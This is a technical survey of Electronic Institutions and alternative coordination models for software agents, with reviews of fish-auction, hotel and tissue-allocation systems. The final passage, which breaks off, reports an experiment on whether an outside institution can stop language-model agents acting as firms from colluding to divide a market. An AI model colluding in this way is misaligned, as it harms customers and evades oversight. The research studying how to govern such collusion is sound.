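|---|---|---|
| Bob creates the auction and admits Alice and Dan | Bob | w0 |
| Bob opens the auction, starts the round for box 17 and offers it at 10 | Bob | w4 |
| Alice asks for the ambient just before Dan does, and Bob passes it to her | Alice | w4 |
| Alice bids 10 and records her bid | Alice | w5 |
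| Bob asks for the ambient and Alice passes it to him | Bob | w5 |
| Bob offers box 17 at 11 | Bob | w4 |
| Dan asks for the ambient again and Bob passes it to him | Dan | w4 |

Dan's first request fails because the scene has moved to w5, where only Bob may speak. Dan learns this before he bids, which is better than sending a bid that has already become invalid.

An agent that wants to join a scene sends a request to everyone in the institution, and the holder replies. In the worst case, the request has to go to every agent in the network. If nobody answers, the agent concludes that the scene is not running and starts it. Two agents that arrive together could both conclude this and start separate auctions. Joseph and colleagues avoid part of the problem in their auction house by letting only staff create the auction, so buyers can only join an existing one.

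Alice's bid takes five messages. She asks for the current state, receives it, asks for the ambient, receives that, and sends her bid. The holder could check the state for her, which saves two messages, but Bob then needs two more to get the ambient back. Sending a message through AMELI takes four, plus the replies and updates, so removing the central platform does not clearly reduce the traffic.

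Passing the state around works well among agents that trust each other. In an auction, it puts each bidder in charge of the record just when that bidder has most to gain from changing it. While Alice holds the ambient in w4, she can do several things that a scene manager would prevent:

- She can keep it and say nothing. Dan cannot bid, and Bob cannot end the round when the time is up, because he may not change the state.
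- She can record a bid of 1 euro in her own name and move the scene to w6, where Bob's next step is to declare the box sold at the recorded bid. Bob's program would catch this only if it kept its own copy of the prices.
- Her program can crash. The record of the auction exists only in the holder's process, and the algorithm makes no backup.

Even an honest holder has an advantage. In Joseph and colleagues' worked example, a second agent asks for the ambient, but the holder ignores the request because it can send the next message itself. In a negotiation where both sides may speak at any point, one side could make several offers before the other got a turn.

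A designer could reduce these risks by having the auctioneer hold the ambient throughout and receive all the bids. That would restore a central scene manager, controlled by the auctioneer, whom the market's participants already have to trust.

### Constraints, networks and parallel participation

The algorithm does not translate every part of an institution. It calls procedures to translate a message's constraints and updates, but Joseph and colleagues treat those procedures as outside the scope of their document. The rule that a bid must equal the current price is easy to translate by hand, but a general translator would have to handle any condition that the institution's designers can write. The algorithm also has no step for an edge labelled with a timeout, although the coordination language has a timeout operation, which the hand-translated auction uses.

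Joseph and colleagues had not finished translating performative structures, and they expected the translation to work only for networks without parallel participation. An agent in ambient LCC is an ambient, which can be in only one of two neighbouring places at a time. A trade manager that has to be in the meeting room and a trade room at once would need a second copy of itself, which the language does not provide. The paper's own example conflicts with this restriction, because at one transition the code uses "par" to send a member of staff into the auction and the sellers' settlement scene together.

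One workaround would be to give each of the two jobs to a separate staff agent. This would not help a buyer who wants to bid in two auctions, because two buying agents would have to share one credit limit.

Robertson reports that Sierra's group at the IIIA added a translation facility to ISLANDER, so a designer could draw an institution and get LCC from the drawing. He doesn't say whether the facility covered constraints or networks, but warns that translators between languages this complex are hard to build. Another method is to write an interpreter for the other language in LCC itself. Li used this method for business workflows, having also built translators from BPEL4WS, a language for describing workflow among web services.

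Besana and Barker later worked on some of the same gaps by proposing extensions to LCC for parallel composition and abstraction. They evaluated the extensions against part of the Service Interaction Patterns, a standard set of test cases for languages that describe processes.

### What happened to norms

The translation omits norms. Joseph and colleagues describe the form of norm built on "uttered" in their introduction to Electronic Institutions, but neither the mapping nor the algorithm includes it. This is surprising, since they chose not to build on BPEL4WS partly because it does not support specifying norms.

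They also omit governors, and acknowledge that agent ambients "do not quite ensure" that agents follow an institution's norms. Ambients could in principle accommodate governors. Cai, Gao and colleagues propose a different ambient calculus, RBA, in which each ambient has "role-governors" that regulate what agents in a role may do, and they illustrate it with an electronic institution. But a system with no central infrastructure still needs someone to run the governors, and traders should not run their own.

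A designer can recover part of the payment norm in plain LCC by making payment a step in the buyer's clause:

```
sold(G, P, B) ⇐ a(auctioneer, X) then
( pay(G, P) ⇒ a(accountant, Z) par a(buyer, B) )
```

After winning a box, the buyer pays for it while continuing to bid. The protocol specifies what an honest program should do and when. But if Dan's program stops before paying, the protocol contains only an unfinished step, and other agents have no list of debts to consult. The designer also has to write the payment into every clause where a buyer can win something, whereas one norm can cover them all.

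Later work on LCC treated permissions and obligations differently. Robertson describes methods that check an agent's own permissions and obligations, in real time, against the protocols it takes part in. Suppose Alice's owner forbids her to pay before somebody has inspected the fish. The check could warn her against an auction whose protocol requires payment first. This gives finer control over which interactions an agent enters, but each agent needs a formal statement of its permissions and obligations, and software to reason about them. The check protects Alice from protocols that conflict with her own rules, but it doesn't help a seller whose buyer never pays.

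### Brittle protocols

People have used LCC for tasks such as sharing data about protein structures and simulating the response to floods in the Trentino region of Italy. According to Robertson, this experience showed that LCC protocols can be brittle. If the agents do not fit the protocol exactly, the interaction fails. Programmers can write protocols that allow for more cases, but this adds work to every protocol, so researchers looked for general remedies. Robertson identifies three causes of the brittleness.

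The main cause is that agents describe the world in different terms. A buyer programmed with the word "hake" cannot respond to an offer of "merluza". An Electronic Institution avoids this by requiring all agents to use its vocabulary. LCC is meant for agents that have not agreed on a vocabulary beforehand, so researchers developed ways to match an agent's terms with those in the protocol. Some of these methods use statistics on which terms occurred together in earlier interactions.

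A second cause appears in the two-clause protocol for selling squid. Carla's constraint allows any price from 8 euros up, but she has to choose one to make an offer. If she chooses 14, the sale fails, although any price from 8 to 12 would have suited both her and Alice. Researchers added finite-domain constraints, which let an agent commit to a set of possible values and narrow it down later. Carla could then offer a range of 8 to 15 euros, and Alice could reply with 8 to 12. But Carla's offer reveals her lowest price, so this approach is better suited to cooperative tasks, such as arranging a delivery date, than to haggling.

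The third cause is that agents originally could take part in a protocol or stay out, but could not change its structure as they went along. This is a particular problem in arguments, where what participants should be able to say next may depend on the structure of what they have already argued. For one class of argumentation systems, researchers developed methods that generate the protocol during the conversation. Doing this more generally is harder, because an agent that changes its own part may leave the others waiting for messages it will no longer send. In 2012, Robertson still considered it an unsolved problem to adapt a protocol locally without breaking the interaction.

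## What other coordination languages and institution models offer

LCC is one of several ways to coordinate agents without a platform such as AMELI. Four others differ in what the designer writes, where the record of the conversation is kept, and who checks that agents follow the rules.

A small purchase is enough to compare coordination languages and institution models. Alice requests a box of squid, Carla offers a price, and Alice accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, Carla delivers the squid and Alice pays. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) uses the same kind of purchase to compare protocol languages.

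### Shared data spaces: Linda and TuCSoN

In Linda, which David Gelernter designed at Yale University in the 1980s, programs do not send each other messages. They write records, called tuples, into a shared space, and other programs look there for tuples that match a pattern. The operation `out` writes a tuple, `rd` copies a matching one, and `in` takes it out of the space. A program that finds no match waits until one appears. With p1 as the number of the purchase, the two programs could run like this:

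| Step | Alice's program | Carla's program |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `out(request, p1, squid)` | `in(request, ?id, squid)` |
| Offer | `in(offer, p1, ?price)` | `out(offer, p1, 10)` |
| Acceptance | `out(accept, p1)` | `in(accept, p1)` |
| Delivery | `in(delivered, p1)` | `out(delivered, p1)` |
| Payment | `out(pay, p1, 10)` | `in(pay, p1, ?amount)` |

Alice doesn't need Carla's address, and Carla's program doesn't have to be running when Alice writes her request. If two fishmongers are waiting for requests, only one can take Alice's, because removing a tuple is an indivisible step.

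However, the designer has written no protocol, so the order of the steps exists only in the two programs. The space accepts any tuple from any program that can reach it. A third program could take Carla's offer before Alice sees it, or write a payment tuple for money that nobody has sent. To prove that deliveries lead to payments, the designer would have to examine every program with access to the space.

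TuCSoN, which Andrea Omicini and Franco Zambonelli introduced in the late 1990s, makes the space programmable by letting the designer attach rules, called reactions, that run whenever a program reads, writes or removes a tuple. One reaction could delete any payment that differs from the price offered. Another could hold back Carla's delivery note until Alice's payment arrives, then release both together. These rules apply to every program that uses the space, much as a scene manager's rules apply to every agent in a scene. *Artificial institutions* (Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, 2007) mentions a proposal by Rubino and co-authors to express an institution's norms in TuCSoN. TuCSoN is a plausible foundation, but the designer has to build roles, scenes and debts out of reactions.

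Boella and van der Torre (2006) raise a more general objection in *Coordination and Organization*. They argue that coordination languages handle information, while organisations deal in value, which behaves differently. A program can copy a tuple that records 10 euros any number of times, but Alice can spend her 10 euros only once.

Their example is the letter of credit, by which a buyer's bank guarantees payment once the supplier proves that the goods are on their way. A diagram of the procedure fixes the order of fifteen exchanges between five parties, but not the amounts. If the buyer's bank pays out 1,000 euros and charges a fee of 20, the buyer must pay it at least 1,020, but the diagram doesn't require this. Electronic Institutions handle amounts only slightly better, since they can record a trader's credit as an attribute but the designer has to write every addition and subtraction.

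### Law-Governed Interaction

Naftaly Minsky, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, developed Law-Governed Interaction (LGI) to enforce rules without a central mediator. Each agent has a controller that handles the agent's messages, much as a governor does. The designer writes a law that determines what a controller does when its agent sends or receives a message. All controllers apply the same law, but each keeps a record only of its own agent. Moses, the toolkit that Criado and colleagues criticised for checking messages locally, implements LGI.

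The law has to be local. As Paes, Carvalho and colleagues (2007), in *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior*, explain, a ruling may depend only on the event itself and the context of the agent concerned, and may order only operations at that agent. This is enough for the purchase. Suppose Alice's controller records a balance of 50 euros:

| Event at Alice's controller | What the law could order |
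|---|---|
| Alice accepts a price of 10 euros | check that her balance covers it, set 10 euros aside, and forward the message |
| Carla's delivery notice arrives | pass it on to Alice and start a three-day clock |
| Alice sends the payment | forward it and stop the clock |
| The three days end without a payment | send Carla the 10 euros set aside |

The last row goes beyond AMELI, which only keeps an unpaid debt on a list. The designer can also prove from the law alone that no buyer accepts more than her balance covers. The proof assumes that the controllers are genuine, so Carla has to trust whoever runs Alice's controller.

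Local enforcement becomes awkward when a rule concerns the whole market. A buyer's own controller can easily enforce a daily limit on that buyer's requests by counting them. But to enforce a limit of 100 boxes across all sellers, the controllers would have to keep a common count, and Paes and colleagues warn that the protocols for this may not scale.

Their own system, M-Law, goes to the other extreme and sends every message through one mediator. This makes market-wide rules simple to write, but they concede that the mediator may become a bottleneck. They tried M-Law on a simplified version of SELIC, the Central Bank of Brazil's depository for government securities. SELIC had 4,900 participants in 2004, while the prototype had ten agents, so the trial did not test whether the mediator becomes a bottleneck. AMELI, with one manager per scene, falls between the two extremes.

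### Protocols based on information

Munindar Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, in 2011. The designer specifies what information each message requires and what it creates. For example, `Offer[in ID, in item, out price]` means that the seller must already know the purchase number and the item, and that the offer fixes the price. BSPL has no notation for the order of messages. The table summarizes Chopra and colleagues' purchase protocol.

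| Message | Sender | Must already know | Creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | buyer | nothing | ID, item |
| Offer | seller | ID, item | price |
| Accept | buyer | ID, item, price | decision, address |
| Reject | buyer | ID, item, price | decision, OK |
| Deliver | seller | ID, item, address | dropOff |
| Payment | buyer | ID, price, dropOff | OK |

The last two columns determine the order of the messages. Carla cannot deliver before Alice accepts, because only the acceptance contains an address. Alice cannot both accept and reject, because each message creates "decision" and a value can be set only once per purchase. The purchase is complete when "OK" has a value, which happens after a rejection or a payment.

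*Langshaw* (2026) sets out the rule for sending a message formally. Here K_x p means that agent x knows the values p:

`x may send m if K_x p_in and ¬K_x p_out; afterwards, K_x p_out`

To send a message, an agent must know all of the message's "in" values and none of its "out" values. Sending the message adds the "out" values to the agent's knowledge. That knowledge only grows, so no later message can change a price.

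Each agent keeps its own history of the messages it has sent and received, and there is no shared record of the purchase. A filter inside the agent compares each outgoing message with that history. Messages may arrive in any order. If Alice buys two boxes at once, Carla can answer the requests in either order, because the IDs distinguish them.

Chopra and colleagues also require that any message an agent was right to send must be acceptable when it arrives. Electronic Institutions don't meet this requirement. In the auction with rising prices, Dan could send a valid bid and have it refused because Alice's reached the software first. In BSPL, both bids would be legitimate messages, and the auctioneer would choose between them afterwards. This removes the need for software to put the bids in order, but the buyers have to trust the auctioneer's choice.

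The buyers must also trust each other's filters. Chopra and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that agents never send incorrect messages. This is reasonable between companies with a long relationship, but not in an open market. Basic BSPL also has no conditions that compare values, such as a rule that a bid must exceed the last one by 5 euros.

The protocol also doesn't oblige Alice to pay, because it only makes payment possible. Designers can add the obligation in a second language, Cupid. In an example from Chopra and colleagues, an acceptance creates the buyer's commitment to pay, delivery within three days makes it binding, and payment within three days of delivery discharges it. If Alice accepts on Monday and Carla delivers on Wednesday, Alice has until Saturday to pay. The basic norms of Electronic Institutions have no such deadlines.

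But each party works out the state of the commitment from its own history. If the payment message is delayed, Alice's record will show the debt as paid and Carla's as overdue. *Tosca* (2017) addresses this by generating an additional protocol whose messages make the two records match.

Singh and colleagues have built methods for verifying that agents can always complete a BSPL protocol and that the protocol is safe, meaning that no two messages can give different values for the same piece of information. *Kiko* (2026) bases a programming model for agents on BSPL. BSPL is still rather low-level. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) compares it to an assembly language, and acknowledges that the field has no account yet of how to build highly scalable systems this way. In Langshaw, a newer language that compiles into BSPL, the designer specifies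 which roles have the "sayso" over each piece of information.

### Multiparty session types

A type system normally stops a programmer from, say, adding a number to a name. Session types extend the idea to conversations. In the multiparty version, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone introduced in 2008, the designer writes one global protocol:

`Request; Offer; then either (Accept; Deliver; Payment) or Reject`

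A tool then derives each participant's part, which theorists call its projection. Alice's part is to send a request, receive an offer, and choose whether to accept. Carla's is to receive the request, send an offer, and receive Alice's decision. The compiler checks each program against its projection, so a version of Alice's program that paid before receiving the squid would not compile. While the programs run, the state of the purchase is each program's position in its own part, plus any messages in transit.

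Multiparty session types make it possible to prove properties of a whole conversation before it starts. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) proves deadlock-freedom and liveness for sessions whose participants all have suitable types. Deadlock-freedom means that participants never get stuck waiting for each other, and liveness means roughly that no participant waits forever.

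Not every global protocol has a projection. Suppose a carrier joins the purchase and collects the squid if Alice accepts the offer. If she declines, nobody tells the carrier, who cannot know whether to keep waiting. The tool rejects this protocol until the designer adds a message that cancels the collection. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) avoids this problem in its language for coordinating language-model agents. Every choice in the language has an owner, who announces the outcome to the others, so a projection always exists. The guarantee against deadlock holds even for workflows generated while the system is running.

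Session types are less convenient when the order of two steps doesn't matter. Chopra and colleagues wrote a protocol that let the buyer pay before or after the goods arrive. Scribble, a language based on session types, rejected it because the two parties might choose different orders, leaving the buyer waiting for the goods and the seller for the money. BSPL accepts the protocol because either party may go first, although it does not prevent both from waiting. In an Electronic Institution, a graph with four states is enough (neither step done, paid, delivered, both done), because the scene manager puts the messages in order.

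They also found that Scribble checks the type of data in a message but not its value, so Alice could ask for squid and receive an offer of hake. That criticism is now dated, since *Provable Coordination* points to an extension of Scribble that also verifies data. The comparison may favour BSPL, because Singh, one of the three people who made it, designed BSPL, and its criteria centre on decentralisation, BSPL's main purpose. The individual examples are still informative, because the team ran its Scribble protocols through Scribble's own tools.

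The main difficulty in an open market is that compile-time checking requires the program's source code. Carla's owner can check Carla's program but not Alice's. The proof covers the purchase only if both programs pass. Otherwise something has to monitor the messages at run time, as the governor does.

### The approaches side by side

The table adds LCC and Electronic Institutions to the comparison.

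| | Roles | Composition of conversations | Obligations | Central mediation | Asynchronous messages | Formal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | none | programs share a space | none | the shared space | yes | only one program can remove a given tuple |
| TuCSoN | built from reactions | programs share one or more spaces | built from reactions | each programmable space | yes | a reaction takes full effect or none |
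| LGI | defined in the law | one law can cover many conversations | yes, with deadlines | none; one controller per agent | yes | whatever follows from the local law, if controllers are genuine |
| BSPL | yes | protocols share information | in a second language, such as Cupid | none | yes, in any order | values never conflict; agents can finish |
| Session types | yes | sequences, choices and loops | none | none | yes, in order between each pair | no deadlock, if every program passes the check |
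| LCC | yes, and agents can change role partway | one role leads to another | only as steps in the protocol | none | yes | model checking of finite protocols |
| Electronic Institutions | yes, with rules on combining them | a network of scenes | norms that connect scenes | yes | yes, but each scene handles one message at a time | checks on the specification; enforcement at run time |

According to Fornara and colleagues, a network of scenes can also take the place of a single scene in a larger network. The designer of a federation of markets could therefore draw one auction house and insert it several times.

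### What the institutional level adds and what it gives up

An Electronic Institution gives the designer ready-made concepts that a purchase between strangers needs and most protocol languages lack. It admits Alice under a role, checks her messages without seeing her code, and records her debt when she moves to another conversation. It can also keep one balance for her across all her conversations. Fornara and colleagues describe a trader's credit as a single variable that changes whenever the trader commits to pay, in any scene. Two sellers using BSPL would each know only their own dealings with Alice, so she could promise both of them the same 50 euros.

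The first drawback of electronic institutions is that they are centralised, since the operator's software sees every message and decides the order. Chopra and colleagues object to this on principle, arguing that rules specific to an application belong in the agents, since an infrastructure that enforces them is no longer general. The objection applies only partly to AMELI, which can run any specification without reprogramming, but agents still cannot trade when the platform is down.

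One alternative is to treat an institution as one more agent in the system. Alice and Carla would then deal with each other directly, and the fishermen's guild would receive only the messages that concern it, such as notices of payment. The guild could still keep accounts and expel bad payers, but it could no longer stop a forbidden message from reaching its recipient.

Scenes also limit fine-grained concurrency. A scene cannot process Alice's payment and Carla's delivery notice simultaneously, even though neither affects the other. This delays a purchase by a few milliseconds, but it matters more in a conversation with hundreds of participants whose messages are mostly independent.

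The framework also gives up guarantees about the agents' programs. ISLANDER checks the specification but not the programs, so a programmer whose buyer agent pays at the wrong moment finds out only when the governor refuses the message. This seems avoidable. A tool could derive each role's part from a scene's graph, as the translation into LCC does, and let traders check their programs against it before entering. The operator would keep the governors for traders who hadn't checked theirs.

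LGI comes closest to combining the advantages, since its controllers enforce rules on unknown agents without a central platform. It is the better choice where rules, such as credit limits, apply to individual traders. An auction is harder to decentralise because someone has to decide which bid came first.

### Organisations with goals

Some models work at the same level as Electronic Institutions but include things the framework omits, such as a system's goals. According to Fornara and colleagues, a designer can record indicators, such as the rate of successful agreements, and program staff agents to respond to them, but the specification does not include the institution's purpose.

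OperA, which Virginia Dignum developed in a 2004 thesis, starts with goals. *Embracing AWKWARD! Real-time Adjustment of Reactive Plans Using Social Norms* (Methnani, Antoniades and Theodorou, 2022) describes its three parts. The organisational model sets out objectives and ways to reach them. The social model contains contracts in which agents take on the duties of a role, and the interaction model contains those agents' agreements about particular interactions. In OperA, the travel institution's aim of having reliable providers could be an objective, and a hotel's contract could state what the hotel must do to be reliable.

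Stating a goal does not make agents pursue it, so OperA still needs norms and a way to enforce them. Methnani and colleagues build enforcement into each agent by giving it its own copy of OperA, which checks whether the agent is meeting its obligations in the current scene. If it isn't, the copy moves the neglected behaviour up the agent's list of priorities.

They demonstrate this in the video game DOTA2, where players in supporting roles are expected to let a teammate collect gold first. An agent that breaks this convention has its priorities rearranged until it complies. This approach suits a team whose members want to cooperate. But in a market, Alice's owner would have to install the software that makes her pay, and a dishonest owner would leave it out.

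### Acts that count as other acts

The framework also lacks general rules about what a message counts as. In the philosopher John Searle's analysis, such a rule gives one thing the status of another within a particular context. King, in *Governing Governance* (2016), illustrates this with banknotes, which are printed paper but have the status of money within the European Union.

OCeAN, a model by Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, splits such a rule into a convention and an authorisation. The convention specifies which message performs which act. For instance, a declaration sent to all participants counts as opening the auction. The authorisation specifies who can perform the act and when. For instance, the auctioneer can open the auction once at least two participants have registered. The designer can therefore change who may open an auction without changing the message that opens it.

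OCeAN also distinguishes acts that an agent has no authority to perform from acts that it is forbidden to perform. If Dan, a buyer, declares the auction open, the declaration has no effect. If Bob, the auctioneer, opens it an hour before the rules allow, the auction is open, but Bob has violated a commitment. An Electronic Institution would normally block both messages. To represent an act that is valid but forbidden, the designer has to add an edge for it, as in the fish auction that accepts bids from buyers without credit so that it can fine them.

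Separating authority from obligation creates a new way for rules to conflict. In OCeAN's auction example, a norm obliges the auctioneer to open the auction at the appointed time if two participants have registered. If one of them then withdraws, the auctioneer is still obliged to open the auction but no longer has the authority to do so. Fornara, Viganò and colleagues left sanctions and the detection of such conflicts to future work. ISLANDER offers limited checks of formal properties at design time. In the later comparison, OCeAN still had none, and one prototype slowed down as the number of agents grew.

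InstAL, from the University of Bath, is stronger on analysis. The designer specifies which events in the world generate which institutional events, and how these change agents' powers, permissions and obligations. A solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming, can then list the possible histories. For the purchase, the designer could ask for every sequence of six events that ends with the squid delivered but not paid for. King builds on this reasoning to check whether one institution's rules comply with those of a higher one, as national legislation must comply with a charter of rights. If the rules conflict, the software looks for the smallest changes to the counts-as rules that would restore compliance.

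Fornara and colleagues also include ANTE, a platform for electronic contracts from the University of Porto, where agents can establish norms among themselves during a run. ANTE supplies default rules that apply unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, a default rule might give buyers 30 days to pay, but Alice and Carla could agree on three. If Alice pays late, the outcome can depend on whether Carla is willing to accept the delay. ANTE can also raise penalties when violations increase, though its designers recognise that heavier penalties make contracts riskier and may discourage agents from signing them. In the standard form of Electronic Institutions, the designer decides all of this in advance.

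### Shadow institutions

All these models expect participants to use the system's own messages, which people seldom want to do. Murray-Rust, Papapanagiotou and Robertson (2015), in *Softening electronic institutions to support natural interaction*, point out that a person who joins an Electronic Institution has to find it, commit to its protocol, learn its language, and fit each remark to the current state. They propose "shadow institutions", which follow a conversation on an existing social network without controlling it.

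Their main example helps a group on Twitter arrange dinner. The designer writes the protocol in LSC, an extension of LCC with three special conditions. The condition e(t) means that a person must supply the value t, i(t) that software computes it, and k(t) that the system stores or announces it. A participant's vote looks like this:

`vote(Time, Place) ⇒ a(coordinator, C) ← e(vote(Time, Place))`

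Each person has a shadow agent, a software agent that watches their messages. When a message matches a pattern for a vote, the shadow agent casts that vote in the protocol. Once somebody calls for a decision, the coordinator chooses a restaurant and posts the result. Other messages have no effect.

The approach depends on reading messages correctly. Murray-Rust and colleagues use regular expressions, which are simple text patterns. The ones they print would treat these messages as follows (the second is their own example, the others are invented):

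| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| "Lets meet at Wedgewoods at eight" | a vote for Wedgewoods at eight |
| "Lets meet at The Southern at nine thirty" | nothing, because the pattern allows one word for the place |
| "Sorry, I'm in London tonight" | the sender joins the dinner |
| "We don't have enough votes yet" | a call for the decision |

Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are brittle and that misreading a message misrepresents what people want. They argue that the protocol helps because only a few kinds of message matter at any point. Current language models would handle all four messages easily, but the designer would still need to let people notice and correct the remaining mistakes, for example by having the system post a summary before it books a table.

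With the looser design, nobody has to install anything or learn a protocol, and the designer can release an unfinished version and improve it by watching where people depart from it. The institution can also rely on existing trust. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that people sell things on a department's mailing list without a formal reputation system, because they know each other.

A shadow institution, however, cannot forbid anything. If Alice writes that she will take the squid for 10 euros, it can record an acceptance and remind her to pay, but it cannot check her credit first or stop her from promising the same money to someone else. It may also interpret people's messages without their consent. In the dinner example, the organiser may be the only person who knows that software is interpreting the conversation. Murray-Rust and colleagues present this as a sign of how little people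 have to do to use the system, but someone who doesn't know about the software cannot object to how it has interpreted their messages.

The evidence is also thin, consisting of working versions for arranging dinners, sharing taxis and testing hypotheses on personal data, with no field trials reported. Arranging a dinner is a sensible place to start, because mistakes do little harm and friends can sort them out themselves. In a fish auction among strangers, mistakes can be costly and harder to resolve, and a buyer who had bid too much could claim that the software had misunderstood.

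## What systems and experiments have shown

Designers have applied the framework or its ideas to fish markets, hotels and hospitals, but published few measurements of how the systems performed. The table shows the stage three systems had reached when their designers described them.

| System | What the designers specified | What ran | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASFIT, for fish auctions (2004) | a complete institution in ISLANDER | AMELI, in a pilot with two auction houses | two bidding strategies in simulation, without published figures |
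| A hotel information system (2006) | workflows, with an Electronic Institution still to come | a workflow engine with software agents, in 10 hotels | nothing reported |
| Carrel, for human tissue (2002) | roles, scenes and a norm in ISLANDER's text format | a first prototype | nothing reported |

### MASFIT: bidding at several ports at once

Cuni, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *MASFIT*, describe auctions in which the price falls every 250 milliseconds. At that speed, a bid from a distant computer could easily arrive too late.

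The designers therefore split the bidder's work between two programs. The buyer agent runs at a service provider and decides which lots to bid for and how much to offer. It sends its orders to a simple staff agent, called a remote control, on the auction house's computers. The remote control waits until the falling price reaches the ordered amount and then bids.

In a run that Cuni and colleagues monitored, three buyer agents ordered bids of 12.50, 12 and 10 euros for the same lot at Tarragona. The first price at or below 12.50 was 12.40, so the agent with the 12.50 order bought three boxes of sardines at that price. Its owner wanted four, and the agent could look for the last one at either Tarragona or Vilanova, the other port in the pilot.

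This arrangement solves the delay, but buyers must reveal their limits to the auction house's software before the bidding starts, whereas a buyer with a button in the hall reveals nothing until the bid. Buyers depend on the house to keep their orders secret. If the winner had known the other two orders, it could have waited until the price was close to 12 euros.

MASFIT is meant to treat software and human buyers equally. However, a remote control can respond as soon as a new price arrives, while a person has to read the display and press a button, which can easily take 250 milliseconds. Cuni and colleagues report no test of whether the faster response gives software buyers an advantage.

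Buyers could set up an agent without programming by filling in a shopping list, choosing a bidding strategy and entering the cost of transport from each port. One family of strategies followed current prices, and another predicted prices from similar past auctions. Buyers could then test the agent on recorded auctions, or in a live auction where the system ignored its bids. Neither test shows how rivals would respond to the agent. For example, a buyer who lost a lot to it might have bid more for the next one.

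The European Union funded the MASFIT pilot with the two auction houses, and some users checked whether the agents' bids were reasonable. In 2004, Cuni and colleagues wrote that the system was "entering commercial exploitation". In 2007, Noriega called it a production system and described teams of agents that followed a shared buying plan, with each agent at a different port.

Neither account gives the number of buyers, the volume of sales or the prices paid. Without these figures, readers cannot check the main economic argument for MASFIT, that remote buyers increase competition and so raise the price fishermen get. The effect might also differ between ports. Buyers who can compare every market will tend to move from expensive ports to cheap ones, which could lower prices in the expensive ones. The auction houses could have measured the effect on prices by comparing what the same fish sold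 for before and after they joined, with an unconnected port as a control.

### A hotel system without an institution

*A Hotel Information System implementation using MAS technology* (Robles, Noriega and colleagues, 2006) describes software from Grupo TCA, a Mexican company. The software was running in ten named hotels with 2,040 rooms in total, and covered work from reservations and housekeeping to accounts.

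Agents connected the staff's screens to databases and a store of business rules. A workflow engine read a script and called the agents as needed. For example, when an employee pressed a key to save a supplier's price list, the engine had one agent check the data and another store it.

The system deployed in the ten hotels was not yet an Electronic Institution. Robles and colleagues acknowledge that the engine had "no control over what is said between agents". Programmers had to code each exchange by hand, and the agents only reacted to requests. The team planned to replace the engine with an Electronic Institution running on AMELI. The deployment therefore shows that a company could put an agent-based system into daily use, but it provides no evidence about scenes, governors or norms.

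### Carrel: allocating human tissue

*Formalizing an Electronic Institution for the distribution of Human Tissues* (Vázquez-Salceda, Padget and colleagues, 2002) specified Carrel, an institution meant to replace the telephone calls hospitals make to tissue banks to find a match for a patient. Hospitals can start with the patient because tissues such as corneas and bone keep for days or weeks. Organs last only hours outside the body, so the search for a recipient starts when a donor becomes available.

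In Carrel, the hospital sends an agent with an electronic envelope. It contains the hospital's certificate, the urgency of the case, the patient's data and the surgeon's criteria, such as the donor's age or a preferred tissue bank. The agent then goes through three scenes:

1. In the reception room, the institution checks the agent's identity and its request.
2. In the exchange room, the agent receives a list of suitable tissues and ranks them, and the institution provisionally assigns one.
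3. In the confirmation room, the agent accepts or refuses the tissue. The institution confirms the assignment if no request with higher priority arrives within a set time.

A fourth scene lets tissue banks report what they have and lets hospitals report how transplants turned out.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues chose an Electronic Institution partly because transplant rules change often. Designers can find and update explicit rules more easily than rules scattered through a program. Under the norm for the most urgent cases, once a valid request has arrived, the institution must not confirm a delivery to any other agent until the urgent patient has been assigned tissue.

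As printed, this norm could bring Carrel to a halt. It does not specify the type of tissue, so an urgent request for skin would also delay every cornea delivery. Two urgent requests would block each other, because each prohibits delivery to the other patient. If an urgent request finds no match, its agent leaves, but the prohibition stays in force because only a delivery can lift it. The designers could correct these problems by adding conditions. However, a test for a single compliant dialogue would not reveal them, since the norm causes no trouble when there are no urgent requests.

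The team had built a first prototype of Carrel on JADE, an agent communication platform. They reported no hospital trial and compared Carrel with other transplant software only by its features. They considered Carrel the first transplant allocation system to combine agents with a formal specification.

### No comparison with other ways of building

None of these teams tested its system against one built another way. Cuni and colleagues compare MASFIT with five other agent marketplaces, but only by listing features. Arcos and colleagues, who use MASFIT as their case study, say the framework's tools shorten development and make maintenance easier, but they give no figures for either benefit.

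Grupo TCA was well placed to compare hotels with and without the agent version, since only ten of the more than 200 hotels using its software had it. A more direct test of the framework would have two teams build the same market, one with ISLANDER and AMELI and the other with ordinary programming tools. Researchers could count each team's hours and faults, then change a rule and measure how long each team took to update its system. The last measurement would be especially useful because the framework is supposed to let an operator change a rule by loading a new file.

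### Fines in a simulated market

Experiments with language-model agents have included the controls that the earlier systems lacked. In January 2026, *Institutional AI* reported a test of whether an outside institution can stop such agents from colluding. The paper cites Electronic Institutions as a source.

The market follows the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. There are two firms and two products. One firm makes product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. The design replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, where each firm could make up to 100 units a round. With Q as the total output of a product, its price was:

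`P = 100 − Q/2`

The table works out three outcomes in that market.

| Outcome | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price of A and B | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms compete | 46.7 A, 26.7 B | 26.7 A, 46.7 B | 63.33 and 63.33 | 1,444 and 1,444 |
| Each keeps to its cheaper product | 60 A | 60 B | 70 and 70 | 1,800 and 1,800 |
| Firm 1 also sells some B | 60 A, 20 B | 60 B | 70 and 60 | 2,000 and 1,200 |

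The first row is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own output. Dividing the market is better for both firms but worse for their customers, and it lasts only if each firm forgoes the extra 200 dollars it could make by selling the other's product.

The firms cannot talk to each other. Each is a language model with instructions to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 30 rounds, and its own notes. The experiment compares three regimes:

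- **Ungoverned:** the firms receive no rules about competition.
- **Constitutional:** each prompt includes a notice that prohibits collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that decisions may be monitored.
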